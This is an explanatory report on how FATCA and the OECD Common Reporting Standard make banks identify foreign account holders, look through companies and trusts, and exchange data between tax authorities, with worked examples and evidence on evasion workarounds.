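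GAO found that foreign institutions had closed some Americans' accounts and refused to open others because of the costs and risks of FATCA. Partly for this reason, approved renunciations of citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016. GAO's evidence on lost accounts comes from documents, focus groups and interviews, including with more than 20 Americans in five countries, so we can't tell from it how common the problem was. Those who renounced were a small fraction of the several million Americans abroad, but renouncing citizenship is an extreme response, and many more people presumably put up with the inconvenience.

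Defenders of FATCA can point to the exemption for small deposits and to the intergovernmental agreements, which removed the duty to close accounts. The agreements also exempt some local banks from reporting if they don't discriminate against resident Americans. These concessions help, but they don't oblige an ordinary commercial bank to keep a customer it would rather lose. A better defence is that the hardship comes largely from taxing by citizenship. If reporting followed tax residence, the teacher's bank would have nothing to send abroad, and a Zurich bank would still have to report the secret account of an American living in Chicago.

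### From an American law to a common standard

European governments had wanted this kind of information about their own residents for years. In a joint statement in February 2012, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to develop the government-to-government route that became Model 1, and to work with the OECD on adapting it into a common system of automatic exchange. In April 2013 the five European countries announced a pilot to exchange the same kind of data among themselves.

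EU law pushed other members in the same direction. Under the most-favoured-nation clause in a 2011 directive on cooperation between tax authorities, a member state that cooperates more widely with a non-EU country than the directive requires can't refuse equally wide cooperation to another member state that asks for it. Once Luxembourg sent account data to the United States, it would have had little basis for refusing France or Germany. In April 2013 Luxembourg announced that it would give up the withholding option and report savers' interest from 2015.

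The banks had less reason to resist by then. They were already building systems to search their customer files for signs of US connections, and could extend the search to other countries for less than the first system had cost. A single international format was also better for them than a dozen national versions of FATCA.

The G20's leaders endorsed automatic exchange as the new global standard in September 2013 and backed the OECD's work on a single set of rules. Their finance ministers endorsed the Common Reporting Standard in February 2014, and the OECD published the full text in July. The OECD borrowed the Model 1 route, in which banks report to their own government, and much of the vocabulary of the American agreements, but it based reporting on tax residence instead of citizenship. The OECD also left out the 30% tax, so a country that declined to join would face political pressure from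 the G20 but no automatic charge on its banks.

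## What the 2014 standard requires of a bank

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) is a set of model rules that each participating country writes into its own law. Banks report to their own country's tax authority, as under FATCA's Model 1 agreements. The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2014) contains the rules and a long official commentary. The second edition (2017) left both unchanged and expanded only the technical guide to the data format. National versions can follow the model closely. For example, Singapore's *Income Tax (International Tax Compliance Agreements) (Common Reporting Standard) Regulations 2016* have the same list of institutions as the OECD's text and make the OECD's commentary a guide to their interpretation.

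### Which institutions and accounts count

Banks are only the most familiar of the four kinds of institution that have to report:

- A depository institution takes deposits in the ordinary course of a banking business.
- A custodial institution holds shares, bonds and similar assets for other people, and earns at least 20% of its gross income from doing so.
- An investment entity earns at least half of its income from trading or managing investments for customers. The term also covers a fund or trust that lives mainly off its own investments, if another financial institution manages it.
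- A specified insurance company sells annuities or policies with a cash value.

Whether a trust counts as an investment entity can depend, oddly, on who manages its assets. If a man puts shares in a trust for his children and his brother manages it alone, the trust isn't a financial institution. If the brother hires a bank to manage the shares at its own discretion, the trust becomes an investment entity, a type of financial institution, and may have to report its own beneficiaries.

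A branch's reporting duties also depend on the country it is in. A German bank's branch in Singapore reports to the Singapore authorities, as a local bank would. A Singapore bank's branch in a country that is outside the CRS has nothing to report under the CRS.

Reportable accounts include deposits, custody accounts that hold securities, stakes in investment entities, annuities and insurance policies with a cash value. These include most of the products savers could have switched to in order to avoid the Savings Directive. The standard doesn't cover houses that people own directly or physical commodities. It sets no minimum balance for individuals, so a bank has to report a foreign resident's account with €50 in it, whereas FATCA lets banks leave out deposits of up to $50,000.

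The OECD exempted institutions and accounts that it thought carried a low risk of tax evasion. Its reasons for each exemption are fairly clear from the conditions it attached.

| Exempt | Main conditions | Why the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, international organisations, central banks | Exemption doesn't extend to commercial banking | No private person owns the money |
| Large pension funds | No member has a right to more than 5% of the assets | Nobody can use the fund as a private account |
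| Pension funds with fewer than 50 members | Contributions depend on pay; non-residents can claim at most 20% of the assets | The money comes from jobs, mostly those of local people |
| Some regulated investment funds | No reportable person invests directly | Other institutions report the investors |
| Trusts with a reporting institution as trustee | The trustee reports everything the trust would | A second report would add nothing |
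| Personal pensions and other tax-favoured savings | Contributions of up to $50,000 a year (or, for pensions, $1 million in a lifetime); limits on withdrawals | Savers can't move large sums in and out |
| Term life insurance | Customers can't take money out without ending the policy | The policy is a poor place to store savings |
| Accounts of estates | The bank has a copy of the will or death certificate | The owner is dead and the account is temporary |
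| Escrow accounts | The money secures a court order, a property sale or similar | The money is tied to a known transaction |
| Credit card overpayments | The issuer prevents or refunds overpayments above $50,000 | Little money can build up |

Countries can add similar low-risk exemptions, as long as these don't frustrate the purpose of the CRS. Banks also don't report accounts that belong to governments, listed companies or other financial institutions.

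### How a bank works out where its customers live

The checks a bank must make, which the OECD calls due diligence, depend on who holds the account, how much is in it, and whether it already existed on a cut-off date that each country chose. For example, if a woman who lives in Munich has kept money in an account at a Singapore bank since the 1990s, her account existed before the cut-off date.

If she has no more than $1 million there, national law may allow the bank to rely on her home address. The address must be the latest one on file and be supported by a document such as an identity card. If her passport shows no address, a recent utility bill will do. A post office box doesn't normally count, and neither does an address that has had the bank's letters returned. If her address is in Munich, the bank treats her as a German resident.

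If the bank can't use the address test, or chooses not to, it searches its electronic records for signs that she lives in a reportable country, meaning one with which Singapore has agreed to exchange data. The signs are:

- a note that she is resident there;
- a home or mailing address there;
- a telephone number there, if she has none in Singapore;
- a standing instruction to transfer money from an investment account to an account there;
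- a power of attorney for someone with an address there;
- an instruction to hold her mail, or an "in care of" address there, if the bank has no other address for her.

If the search finds nothing, the bank can leave the account alone until something changes. If it finds a sign of German residence, the bank has to report her as a German resident, unless it has a signed statement from her and, in most cases, documents that show otherwise.

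The checks are fairly light. If the bank's file contained a Singapore address and a recent Singapore electricity bill, the bank could stop there without looking for her German telephone number. The electronic search also doesn't cover scanned documents.

If her account is above $1 million, the bank must follow the electronic search with a search of her paper file, including the latest account-opening contract and identity documents from the past five years, unless its database already holds all the relevant information. It must also take into account what her relationship manager knows. This is the employee who looks after her affairs and advises her on investments. If he knows that she lives in Munich, the bank has to report the account even if every document in the file gives a Singapore address.

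Relying on what private bankers know about where their richest clients live seems sensible, since they are likely to know. But the rule works only if they disclose it. The OECD's commentary requires only a yearly check, and the bankers don't have to confirm for each account that they know of no foreign residents.

The bank must also add together accounts that its computer systems link to the same customer, so $800,000 in shares and $400,000 on deposit count as $1.2 million. For the $1 million limit, it must include any other accounts that the relationship manager knows are the customer's. The OECD expected banks to finish reviewing the large accounts by the end of the year after the cut-off, and the smaller ones a year later.

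A customer who opens an account after the cut-off date must provide a self-certification, a signed statement of where she is resident for tax. It includes her name, home address and date of birth, and a tax number for each reportable country where she is resident. The bank compares the statement with the documents it has collected under anti-money-laundering rules, but doesn't have to do its own analysis of the tax law. If the documents give a Munich address and she claims to be resident only in Singapore, the bank needs a reasonable explanation, with evidence where appropriate. A diplomatic passport or proof that she is a student with the right visa would be enough.

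A customer's statement of her tax residence stays valid until the bank has reason to doubt it. A new address in Germany would be a reason, but a new German telephone number or a power of attorney for a sister in Germany would not be enough on its own. The customer then has 90 days to confirm or replace her statement. If she does neither, the bank treats her as resident in both Germany and the country she originally named.

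Self-certification is probably the most useful of these checks, because the customer has to give an answer and can be punished for a false one. A careful liar can still pass, because the bank checks her statement against its own files and doesn't have to ask the German tax office whether she is registered there.

A bank does not have to review existing accounts of up to $250,000 held by companies and other entities, if the country and the bank both choose to use this exemption. The OECD allowed it because checks on entities are more complex, and therefore more expensive, than checks on individuals. For accounts above the threshold, the bank checks the entity's address and where it was founded. It then determines whether the entity is passive, meaning it mainly holds investments, and if so, where its controlling persons live.

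Whether a company's accounts exceed the threshold can depend on the bank's software. In one of the commentary's examples, a company has $160,000 in one account and $165,000 in another. The bank must review both if its system links them, because they total $325,000. Otherwise, it need not review either. But savers couldn't exploit the exemption by setting up new companies later, because new accounts have no threshold.

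### One customer's accounts through a full year

Suppose the Munich customer had instead opened her accounts in Singapore in 2020, one for deposits and one for shares, and truthfully certified that she was resident in Germany. The bank's report for 2024 would contain the following information, with amounts invented for this example.

| | Deposit account | Share account |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, country of residence, German tax number, date of birth | The same |
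| Account | Account number, bank's name and identifying number | The same |
| Balance on 31 December 2024 | S$200,000 | S$300,000 |
| Interest | S$4,000 | None |
| Dividends | Not applicable | S$9,000 |
| Other income from the assets | Not applicable | None |
| Proceeds from sales | Not applicable | S$50,000 |

The bank records the account balances on 31 December 2024 and adds up the income for the year. In 2025, by a deadline that Singapore sets, it sends the report to the Inland Revenue Authority of Singapore. The authority collects reports from all the country's institutions and sends those on German residents to the German competent authority by the end of September. German officials can then compare the figures with the account holder's tax return for 2024. By then, the interest she earned in January 2024 is about 20 months old.

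The S$50,000 is what she received for the shares, not her profit. If she had paid S$45,000 for them, her profit would be S$5,000, but the bank doesn't report the purchase price, so the tax office would have to get it from her.

Reported balances also need careful interpretation. If she holds the deposit jointly with a sister in Vienna, the bank reports the full S$200,000 to Germany for her and again to Austria for her sister, so adding up the reports overstates the family's wealth. If she closes the account in November, the bank reports the closure and the interest up to then, but not how much she took out. If she moves to Singapore in March and gives up her German residence, the bank doesn't have to report anything to Germany for that year, not even her income from January and February.

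She could also lower the reported balance by moving money out on 30 December and back in January, but the bank would still report the interest and dividends already paid. The OECD expects national law to treat this as avoidance. A country that already makes its banks report average balances can keep doing so.

The tax number may be missing for accounts opened before the cut-off date. The bank has to ask the customer for it at least once a year until the end of the second year after the year it identified the account as reportable, but it doesn't have to block or close the account if the customer never answers. Fewer than half of the reports under FATCA, the American law, had a valid number, which suggests that this concession is a serious weakness.

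Under amendments that took effect in January 2026, banks must also report whether they have a valid self-certification and whether an account is joint, according to an article on Mondaq, a website for legal and professional commentary. Tax authorities receive the first reports with these details in 2027.

### Residence instead of citizenship

Under the CRS, unlike FATCA, banks report people only to the countries where they are resident for tax, whatever their citizenship. The obvious reason is that almost every country except the United States taxes people by residence. If a German citizen settles permanently in Singapore, Germany generally has no claim on the interest she earns there, and a report would give German officials private information they had little use for.

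The disadvantage is that residence is harder to prove than citizenship, which a passport shows. Residence depends on each country's tax law, and some people are resident in more than one country. In one of the commentary's examples, a person has a permanent home in one country but spends more than six months in another, and both tax the person as a resident. The bank then has to report the whole account to both countries, if both are exchange partners. In most cases the bank relies on addresses and the customer's own word, so anyone who wants to avoid a report has an incentive to acquire a plausible residence somewhere else.

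### The wider approach

A bank has to report only residents of countries on its government's published list of exchange partners. If it looked only for those residents, it would have to search its old accounts again whenever the list grew. That would have happened often in the early years, as about 50 jurisdictions planned to start exchanging data in 2017 and nearly as many in 2018. The OECD therefore included an alternative in an annex, which its *CRS-related FAQs* call the "wider approach". Countries that adopt it have their banks record the tax residence of all foreign customers, whether or not their home countries are partners yet.

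Suppose a Singapore bank reviewing its old accounts finds a customer with an address in Nairobi, while Singapore doesn't exchange data with Kenya. Under the basic rules, the bank can ignore the address, but it has to go back to the file if Kenya becomes a partner. Under the wider approach, it records her as a Kenyan resident straight away and can start reporting as soon as the exchange begins.

This saves banks work in the long run and makes it easier for more countries to join later, but banks also collect personal data that tax authorities may never need. Whether the benefits justify collecting the extra data depends largely on how likely the remaining countries are to join.

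### Enforcement without a withholding tax

The CRS has no counterpart to FATCA's 30% tax, probably because the countries behind it had no easy way to impose one. A hundred countries would have had to agree on a common tax on payments to outsiders, and few had nearly as much power over foreign banks as the United States. The Model 1 agreements had also shown that banks would report under national law, although the threat of the 30% tax remained.

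Enforcement of the CRS starts with national law. Each country must check periodically that its institutions comply, make them keep records for at least five years, and have effective penalties for those that don't. The OECD doesn't set the level of the fines, but it expects countries to penalize signing a false self-certification, and it suggests making a valid self-certification a legal condition of opening an account. A country can instead rely on heavy penalties for customers who don't provide one or for banks that don't take proper steps to get one.

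Tax authorities must also follow up when a bank reports "undocumented" accounts. These are old accounts for which the bank has only a hold-mail instruction or an "in care of" address and can't establish where the owner lives. A simple inquiry may be enough for a few such accounts, but the OECD recommends a full audit of the bank's procedures if the number is unusually large or keeps rising.

Each country also needs a rule against avoidance. The commentary describes a bank that advises a customer to move her account to a sister company in a country outside the CRS, but continues to look after her. The law should treat the first bank as if it still held the account, and make it report. The same rule should cover customers who temporarily move money to an exempt credit card company over the new year, and banks that deliberately keep no electronic records or separate their computer systems so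 that nobody can add up a customer's accounts.

These rules are reasonable, but the country that enforces them doesn't lose the tax when a bank fails to follow them. If a Singapore bank overlooks the Munich address, Germany loses revenue, while the bank keeps a customer and Singapore saves the cost of an inspection. (A country that earns money from hosting data centres would have similar reasons to be lenient with a cloud company that reported its foreign customers badly.) A financial centre loses less business through strict enforcement if its competitors are equally strict. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council* accordingly gives a level playing field as a reason for all financial centres to adopt a single standard.

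The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which has more than 150 members, conducts peer reviews of how countries apply the CRS and expects them to correct gaps in their laws. Reviewers can embarrass a government but can't fine its banks. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) contains the latest results.

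A partner can go further and suspend its exchange agreement with a country that seriously fails to comply, for instance by exempting accounts that people then use to evade tax. This sanction is awkward to use against a tax haven, because the partner would probably lose the data that the haven was still sending.

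## Finding the people behind companies and trusts

Savers escaped the EU Savings Directive by putting their accounts in the name of a Panamanian company. To prevent this, the CRS requires the bank to find out what kind of company holds the account. If the company mainly holds investments, the bank must look for the people who control it and report them to the countries where they live.

The bank doesn't have to do this for a shipping firm or a chain of restaurants. Such companies rarely exist to hide their owners' savings, and reporting on all their shareholders would give tax authorities a lot of data for little benefit.

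### Active and passive entities

The CRS calls companies, partnerships, trusts and foundations "entities". An entity that isn't a financial institution is active if, in the previous year, less than 50% of its gross income was passive and less than 50% of its assets produced passive income or were held to produce it. If it fails either condition, it is passive unless it belongs to one of a few special categories.

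Under the OECD's commentary, passive income generally includes interest, dividends, annuities and gains on securities and currencies. It also includes rents and royalties, unless they come from a business that the entity's own employees help to run. In its 2023 revision of the commentary, published in *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters*, the OECD added that cash is a passive asset even when it earns no interest.

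Suppose a Luxembourg company earns €600,000 in consulting fees and €400,000 in dividends, so only 40% of its income is passive. If it owns €5 million in shares and €200,000 in office equipment, it is still a passive entity because 96% of its assets are passive. The asset limit is useful because income is fairly easy to fake. An owner can pay his own company for imaginary consulting until its fees exceed its dividends, but he would also need to put about €5 million in business assets on its balance sheet.

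The special categories include listed companies and their affiliates, government bodies, charities, start-ups and companies in liquidation. Another covers the holding company of an industrial group, which would fail the 50% test if its only income is dividends, even though those dividends come from factories or shops. To qualify, it must devote at least 80% of its activity to owning, financing or serving subsidiaries that run such businesses, or make up the difference with active business of its own. Private equity funds and similar investment vehicles can't use this category.

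If the entity is active, the bank reports the account at most to the entity's home country and doesn't look for the owners. (This exemption would suit cloud companies badly, because an AI developer that rents chips through a foreign subsidiary is running an active business.)

### Who controls a company

The bank normally asks the company to certify whether it is active or passive. It can skip the question if its own files or public information reasonably show the company is active. If it can't establish the company's status, it must presume the company is passive.

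For a passive company, the bank then looks for the controlling persons, who must be human beings. The CRS takes its definition from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, so banks can use records that they already keep for that purpose. They apply three tests in order:

1. The controlling persons are those who ultimately hold a controlling share of the company. The usual threshold is more than 25%, though the OECD gives this figure only as an example.
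2. If nobody controls the company through ownership, the bank names whoever controls it by other means.
3. If the bank finds no such person either, it names the senior managing official.

Finally, the bank works out where each controlling person is resident for tax and reports those resident in countries its government sends data to.

Suppose the Munich customer owns a Maltese company that owns a Luxembourg company, and the Luxembourg company holds S$5 million in shares at the Singapore bank. The Luxembourg company is the account holder, and it is passive. Its only shareholder is another company, so the bank has to look one level further up, where it finds that the woman in Munich owns 100% of the Maltese company. If Singapore sends data to all three countries, it makes the following reports.

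| Country | Whom the report identifies | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Luxembourg company, and the customer as its controlling person | S$5 million and all the income |
| Luxembourg | The Luxembourg company | S$5 million and all the income |
| Malta | No report | None |

Malta receives nothing because the Maltese company is neither the account holder nor an individual. The extra company therefore doesn't protect the customer, and adding more wouldn't either, as long as the bank follows the chain to the end.

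### Five relatives with a fifth each

Now suppose that five relatives in Munich each own 20% of the Luxembourg company and employ a professional manager who lives in Jersey. None of them owns more than 25%, so the bank finds no controlling person by ownership.

The bank must next ask whether anyone controls the company in some other way. A form for customers of the Pakistani bank Bank AL Habib, *CRS Controlling Person Tax Residency Self Certification Form for Entities*, gives the examples of personal connections to the owners and a part in financing the company. If the grandfather put up all the money and tells the others how to vote, the bank should name him. But it may have no way of knowing this unless the family tells it.

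If the bank finds nobody, it names the manager. Singapore then reports the company to Luxembourg and the manager to Jersey, with the full S$5 million under his name even though he owns none of it. Germany, where all five owners live, gets no report. If the manager lived in Singapore, Singapore wouldn't report any controlling person to another country.

In 2022 the OECD adopted amendments to the CRS, in effect since January 2026, that require banks to state why a person counts as a controlling person. Mauritius, for example, put this into national law with *The Income Tax (Common Reporting Standard) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*. The officials in Jersey can now see that the man is only a manager, so they should have less reason to question him. The change doesn't help Germany because it still has no report.

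Four equal owners are enough to avoid a threshold of "more than 25%", while avoiding a 10% threshold would take ten. FATCA's 10% threshold would have covered all five relatives if they had been Americans. However, a lower threshold requires the bank to identify more people, and a determined family could still divide the shares further.

The gap is less useful to someone who wants to hide her own money. If she really gives 80% of the company to relatives, most of the money is no longer hers. If they only pretend to own it, she still controls the company by other means, and somebody has to lie to the bank. The gap seems most useful to rich families who already share their wealth and trust one another.

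### Trusts

In a trust, a settlor hands assets to trustees, who manage them for beneficiaries. Some trusts also have a protector, who can supervise or replace the trustees. Ownership percentages don't work well for identifying who is behind a trust, because the trustees legally own the assets but can't use them for themselves, and the beneficiaries may have no fixed share until the trustees decide to pay them.

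The CRS therefore treats settlors, trustees, protectors and beneficiaries as controlling persons, regardless of their share or whether they exercise any control. It also includes anyone else with effective control over the trust. If the settlor is a company, the bank must identify the people behind it. According to an OECD FAQ, the bank must report those people every year, not only in the year the trust was set up. Similar rules apply to foundations.

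If the grandfather had put the S$5 million in a passive trust for the other four relatives, with a trustee in Zurich and a family friend in Vienna as protector, the bank would report all five relatives to Germany, the trustee to Switzerland and the friend to Austria. Each report would show the full S$5 million, so the seven reports would total S$35 million. The information about roles is much more useful here, because without it an Austrian official might think the friend owned the money.

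The standard makes some concessions for beneficiaries. If the trust is for "my grandchildren", the bank only needs enough information to be able to identify each grandchild when the trust pays out or the grandchild claims a right to the money. If the trustees decide whether a beneficiary gets anything, countries may also let banks leave that beneficiary out of their reports in years when he or she receives nothing. Such a beneficiary could go unreported for a decade while the trust grew, though the bank would still report the settlor every year.

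### Professionally managed investment entities

The tests above don't normally apply to investment entities, which are companies and trusts that count as financial institutions because a bank or similar firm manages their investments. How the Singapore bank treats such a customer depends on where the customer is resident.

If the investment entity is in a participating country, meaning one that has agreed to send CRS data to Singapore, the Singapore bank doesn't report it or look for the people behind it. The entity must identify its investors and report them to its own tax authority, which passes the data on. A report from Singapore would duplicate this.

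If the entity is in a country without such an agreement, Singapore can't count on anyone there to report the investors, so the bank must treat the entity as passive, even though it is a managed fund, and report its controlling persons. Without this rule, an evader could hire a professional manager for a private fund in a non-participating country, and every bank in the CRS would have to treat the fund as a financial institution and ignore its owner.

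The rule for participating countries is the weaker of the two. A private investment company's only investor may be the man who set it up, and his own company is then responsible for reporting him. In practice a professional manager or administrator probably does the reporting, and may not want to risk its licence for one client. But the bank that holds the money no longer checks who owns the company, so if the company files nothing, the owner's country may receive no information. The risk depends on how well the participating country supervises thousands of small investment companies.

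When a trust is an investment entity, it reports discretionary beneficiaries only for years in which they receive something. The OECD's revised commentary makes this harder to exploit by counting indirect benefits. If the trust pays a beneficiary's tuition, lends him money without interest or writes off his loan, it has to treat that as a payment to him.

### Taking the customer's word

An owner who doesn't want to be identified can claim that his company is active. The CRS then doesn't require the bank to identify the company's controlling persons. The bank can't accept the claim if it has reason to know the claim is false, for example because a company that supposedly trades coffee receives dividends every quarter and never pays for any coffee. But the bank sees only the accounts it holds. If the company's balance sheet lists a $10 million warehouse in Brazil, a clerk in Singapore can't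 easily tell whether the warehouse exists.

Countries have also had some choice in how they define passive income. The 2014 commentary referred banks to each country's own definition, but in 2023 the OECD said that these definitions should match its list in substance.

Information about owners has similar weaknesses. For new accounts, banks' anti-money-laundering checks must meet the Financial Action Task Force's 2012 standard, but for older accounts the 2014 commentary let banks rely on whatever their checks had produced. Much of this information comes from the customer or its lawyers. Ahrens, Hakelberg and Rixen (2020), in *A victim of regulatory arbitrage?*, point out that banks often can't compare it with an official register of owners, because many countries either have no register or have one that is hard to consult or omits the relevant facts.

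### Evidence on shells after 2014

Ahrens and colleagues looked for signs that evaders were using these weaknesses. If an Italian puts his savings in a shell company in a secretive country and the company buys German bonds, official statistics record an investment in the eurozone from that country. If many people started doing this after governments endorsed the CRS in 2014, investment from secretive countries should have grown faster than that from elsewhere.

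They counted a country as secretive if it met two conditions. It had to have the worst possible score for trusts or for companies in an index by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, and it had to either exempt foreign or capital income from tax or have no personal income tax. They compared investments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the eurozone from these countries with those from other countries between 2009 and 2018, allowing for the CRS's general effect on tax havens.

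Holdings of eurozone securities from the secretive countries rose by 22% relative to the others. The estimated increases of 9% for American securities and 14% for British ones could easily be due to chance. Deposits showed no effect, although a rise of about 15% is within the margin of error. The eurozone effect seemed to grow, reaching 58% from the fifth year on, but the differences between years weren't statistically significant.

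It is doubtful that shell companies explain the 22%. Of the 44 secretive jurisdictions, 35 also sold residence rights or passports, another possible way round the CRS, and eurozone investment from the other nine did not increase. The estimate falls most when the analysis leaves out South Korea or South Africa, neither of which is an obvious place to register a shell company. Investment from the secretive jurisdictions had also begun to rise slightly in the year before the CRS, and the figures include money that banks and ordinary companies invested for themselves. Ahrens and colleagues conclude that evaders had used the available workarounds, though not intensively, and that this use may have been increasing.

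There is some evidence that older shell companies became less useful to their owners, who have little reason to pay yearly fees for one that no longer hides their identity. In work on the Panama Papers cited by Ahrens and colleagues, Omartian found that companies set up to avoid the Savings Directive were two to five times as likely to close as comparable ones outside the reach of the EU's version of the CRS.

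Data from South Africa at first seem to support the same conclusion. Johannesen and colleagues found that foreign banks reported about $85 billion in balances for South African owners in 2021. About $65 billion was in personal accounts in tax havens and slightly less than $20 billion was in personal accounts elsewhere, so holding companies held only the small remainder.

The small share held through companies may mean that the rule works. South Africans who expected banks to look through their companies would have had good reason to close them and hold the accounts in their own names, or to take the money home. But the figures include a company's account only if the bank recognised the company as passive and identified a South African behind it. If an owner called his company a coffee trader, or his bank named a manager in Jersey as the person behind it, the account would be missing from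 the total, and the share would look just as small. South Africans may also never have used many shell companies.

A tax authority can't distinguish between these explanations using only the banks' reports. It would need a list of owners from another source, such as a leak from a firm that sets up companies. It could then check how many of the South Africans on the list appear in the reports.

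## The multilateral agreement and the countries outside it

When a Singapore bank identifies a customer who lives in Munich, it reports her account to the Singapore tax authority. The report reaches Germany only if the two governments have agreed to exchange such data, and many pairs of countries that have adopted the CRS have no such agreement. The United States hasn't adopted the CRS, and neither have most of the poorest countries.

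### From a bank's report to an exchange

Singapore's own law must first require its banks to collect and report the data. Singapore then needs a legal basis for sending the data abroad. For nearly all exchanges, this is the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, a treaty on cooperation between tax authorities. Article 6 allows two or more countries to agree to exchange information automatically, but it doesn't oblige them to.

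Countries settle the details in the OECD's *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information* (MCAA). It lists the data to exchange, gives countries nine months after the end of the calendar year to send it, and prescribes a common file format. If German officials think a Singapore bank has reported wrongly, they tell the Singapore authority, which must use its powers under Singapore law to correct the error.

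Jurisdictions send the files through the Common Transmission System, which the Global Forum manages. According to the OECD's 2025 monitoring, every participating jurisdiction uses it. EU members also have their own network for data they send one another.

Countries can use bilateral tax treaties instead, and some do. But 120 countries form 7,140 pairs, so a worldwide system built on separate treaties would have taken a very long time to negotiate.

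### How two countries become partners

In October 2014, 51 countries signed the MCAA, according to FM magazine's *51 countries sign up to automatically exchange financial information* (2014). Signing did not commit them to much. The OECD's *Who can sign the MCAA?* explains that a country could sign before ratifying the Convention and that the start date it gave was only an intention. Albania, for example, signed that month and planned to start by September 2018, according to the OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2025), but it first sent data in 2020.

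To begin exchanging, a country must notify the OECD's secretariat of six things:

- that it has the necessary laws, and when they take effect;
- whether it wants to send data without receiving any;
- how it will transmit and encrypt the data;
- any safeguards for personal data that it requires of its partners;
- that it can keep the data it receives confidential;
- which countries it wants as partners.

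Suppose Singapore lists Germany but not Kenya, while Germany and Kenya both list Singapore. Singapore and Germany have listed each other, so the MCAA takes effect between them once both have filed their notifications and the Convention is in force for both. Singapore and Kenya don't have to send each other account information under the MCAA, even though both have signed it.

The secretariat publishes the matches on the OECD's website, but it shows each country's list of intended partners only to other signatories that request it. An outsider can therefore see that two countries don't exchange data, but not which of them declined.

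Countries built up the network in rounds. It had more than 1,300 bilateral relationships in December 2016, according to *OECD Provides AEOI Update* (2016), a notice on the website of the Bahamas Financial Services Board (BFSB). By March 2024 it had over 5,400, including those under EU law, according to the OECD's *Activated Exchange Relationships for CRS Information*.

The MCAA lets Singapore join without having to send data to members it doesn't trust. An ordinary multilateral treaty would give it the same duties towards all the other parties, so it would have to send data to Kenya as soon as both had ratified, unless it negotiated an exception. Under the MCAA, Singapore can also end the arrangement with one partner, on about a year's notice, and keep the others. This flexibility probably made it much easier to get so many countries to sign, but it also made it possible to leave Kenya out.

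EU members accepted less freedom in dealing with one another. Council Directive 2014/107, usually called DAC2, added the CRS to the EU's 2011 directive on cooperation between tax authorities. Every member state must send the data to every other member state, so France can't exclude Bulgaria. The European Commission can take a government to court if it fails to put the directive into national law. But EU tax directives need a unanimous vote, which was manageable among 28 governments that already shared a court. It is hard to see how a hundred countries could have done the same. For most partners outside the Union, EU members rely on the MCAA.

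### Reciprocity and the choice of partners

Under the MCAA, a country that receives data also sends it. A country may send data without receiving any, and the MCAA then lists it in an annex of non-reciprocal jurisdictions. The OECD's commentary on the parallel agreement for crypto-assets gives the example of a country without an income tax, which would have little use for the data. The MCAA has no category for a country that wants to receive data without sending it.

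In 2009, almost a third of the new treaties havens signed were with other havens, and they might have done the same under the CRS if they had been free to choose their partners. The Global Forum tried to prevent this with a separate political commitment. In 2014 it invited all its members, except developing countries without a financial centre, to adopt the CRS by a fixed date. About 100 jurisdictions agreed to start in 2017 or 2018 and to exchange with all "interested appropriate partners", meaning countries that want the data and meet the standards for keeping it confidential.

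A financial centre that leaves out a qualified country therefore breaks its promise to the Global Forum without breaching the MCAA. The Forum can criticise it in a peer review, but the excluded country can't sue for the data.

Governments are also slow to start exchanging with new partners. In 2026 the Swiss government approved Armenia and Rwanda, according to The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026). Both had started exchanging with other countries in 2025, but Switzerland won't begin until 2028, and only if they pass its checks on confidentiality, data security and compliance with the OECD's rules. It had also consulted on six other candidates, including Cameroon, Senegal and Tunisia, but hasn't approved them yet, possibly because none had begun exchanging by November 2025.

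The Global Forum also looks for "jurisdictions of relevance", countries outside the original commitments that could gain an unfair advantage over participants by staying out. Kazakhstan and Thailand were identified as such and started exchanging information in 2021 and 2023, respectively. Jordan and Montenegro also promised to start in 2023 but had sent nothing by November 2025. Morocco volunteered to start in 2025 but had not done so by November. The Forum identified it as a jurisdiction of relevance that year and expects it to start by 2028.

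### Who takes part

The OECD's counts differ slightly. In its monitoring report, with data to 20 November 2025, it counted 127 jurisdictions that had started exchanging information or committed to do so. The OECD's summary of the report gives 116 that had started and five more expected to start in the coming years. On 2 December, OECD (2025) also gave 116, but with 13 more committed to starting by 2028. The 13 presumably include late starters as well as newcomers. In 2024 the participants exchanged data on 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion.

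Large financial centres have steadily added partners. When the OECD counts the partners each centre sent data to, it includes those for which the centre's banks found no accounts to report.

| Sender | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 66 | 77 | 90 |
| Panama | 32 | 67 | 87 |
| Singapore | 50 | 70 | 86 |
| Cayman Islands | 57 | 73 | 84 |
| Hong Kong | 40 | 67 | 84 |
| Switzerland | 36 | 72 | 83 |
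| United Arab Emirates | 43 | 70 | 81 |
| Bahamas | 36 | 60 | 66 |

No country reached more than 90 partners in 2025, partly because some participants choose not to receive data and others haven't met the confidentiality standards. The increase is still impressive. In 2009, a French person who moved a Swiss account to Panama could be fairly sure of secrecy there. By 2025, Panama was sending data to more countries than Switzerland was.

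Trinidad and Tobago committed to start exchanging information in 2018 but had sent none by November 2025. It may start soon, since Germany has added it to its list of 118 jurisdictions for the 2026 exchange, according to Orbitax's *Germany Publishes Final List of Jurisdictions for Exchange of Financial Account Information*. Orbitax's *Belgium Adds Cameroon, Montenegro, Rwanda, Senegal, and Trinidad and Tobago* (2026) reports that Belgium has also added it to its list, which has 122 jurisdictions.

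A few participants have stopped sending data. Russia sent data to 69 partners in 2021, but the OECD has published no figures for it since then. The gap begins in the year Russia invaded Ukraine, though the OECD doesn't give a reason. Curaçao suspended its exchanges in 2025 to review how it protects the data, and Lebanon hasn't sent data since 2021.

Taking part also does not guarantee that a country's banks report properly. By late 2025, the Global Forum had assessed the laws of 118 jurisdictions and found 97% of them fully or substantially complete. But its first reviews of how well the system worked in practice, which covered 108 jurisdictions, found 68 on track, 19 in need of substantial improvement and 21 with fundamental deficiencies. A second round, which includes visits by assessors, is under way. In October 2026, reviewers met in Athens to discuss 20 country reports, according to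 Dnews' *Πιτσιλής* (2026), a Greek news article.

### The United States

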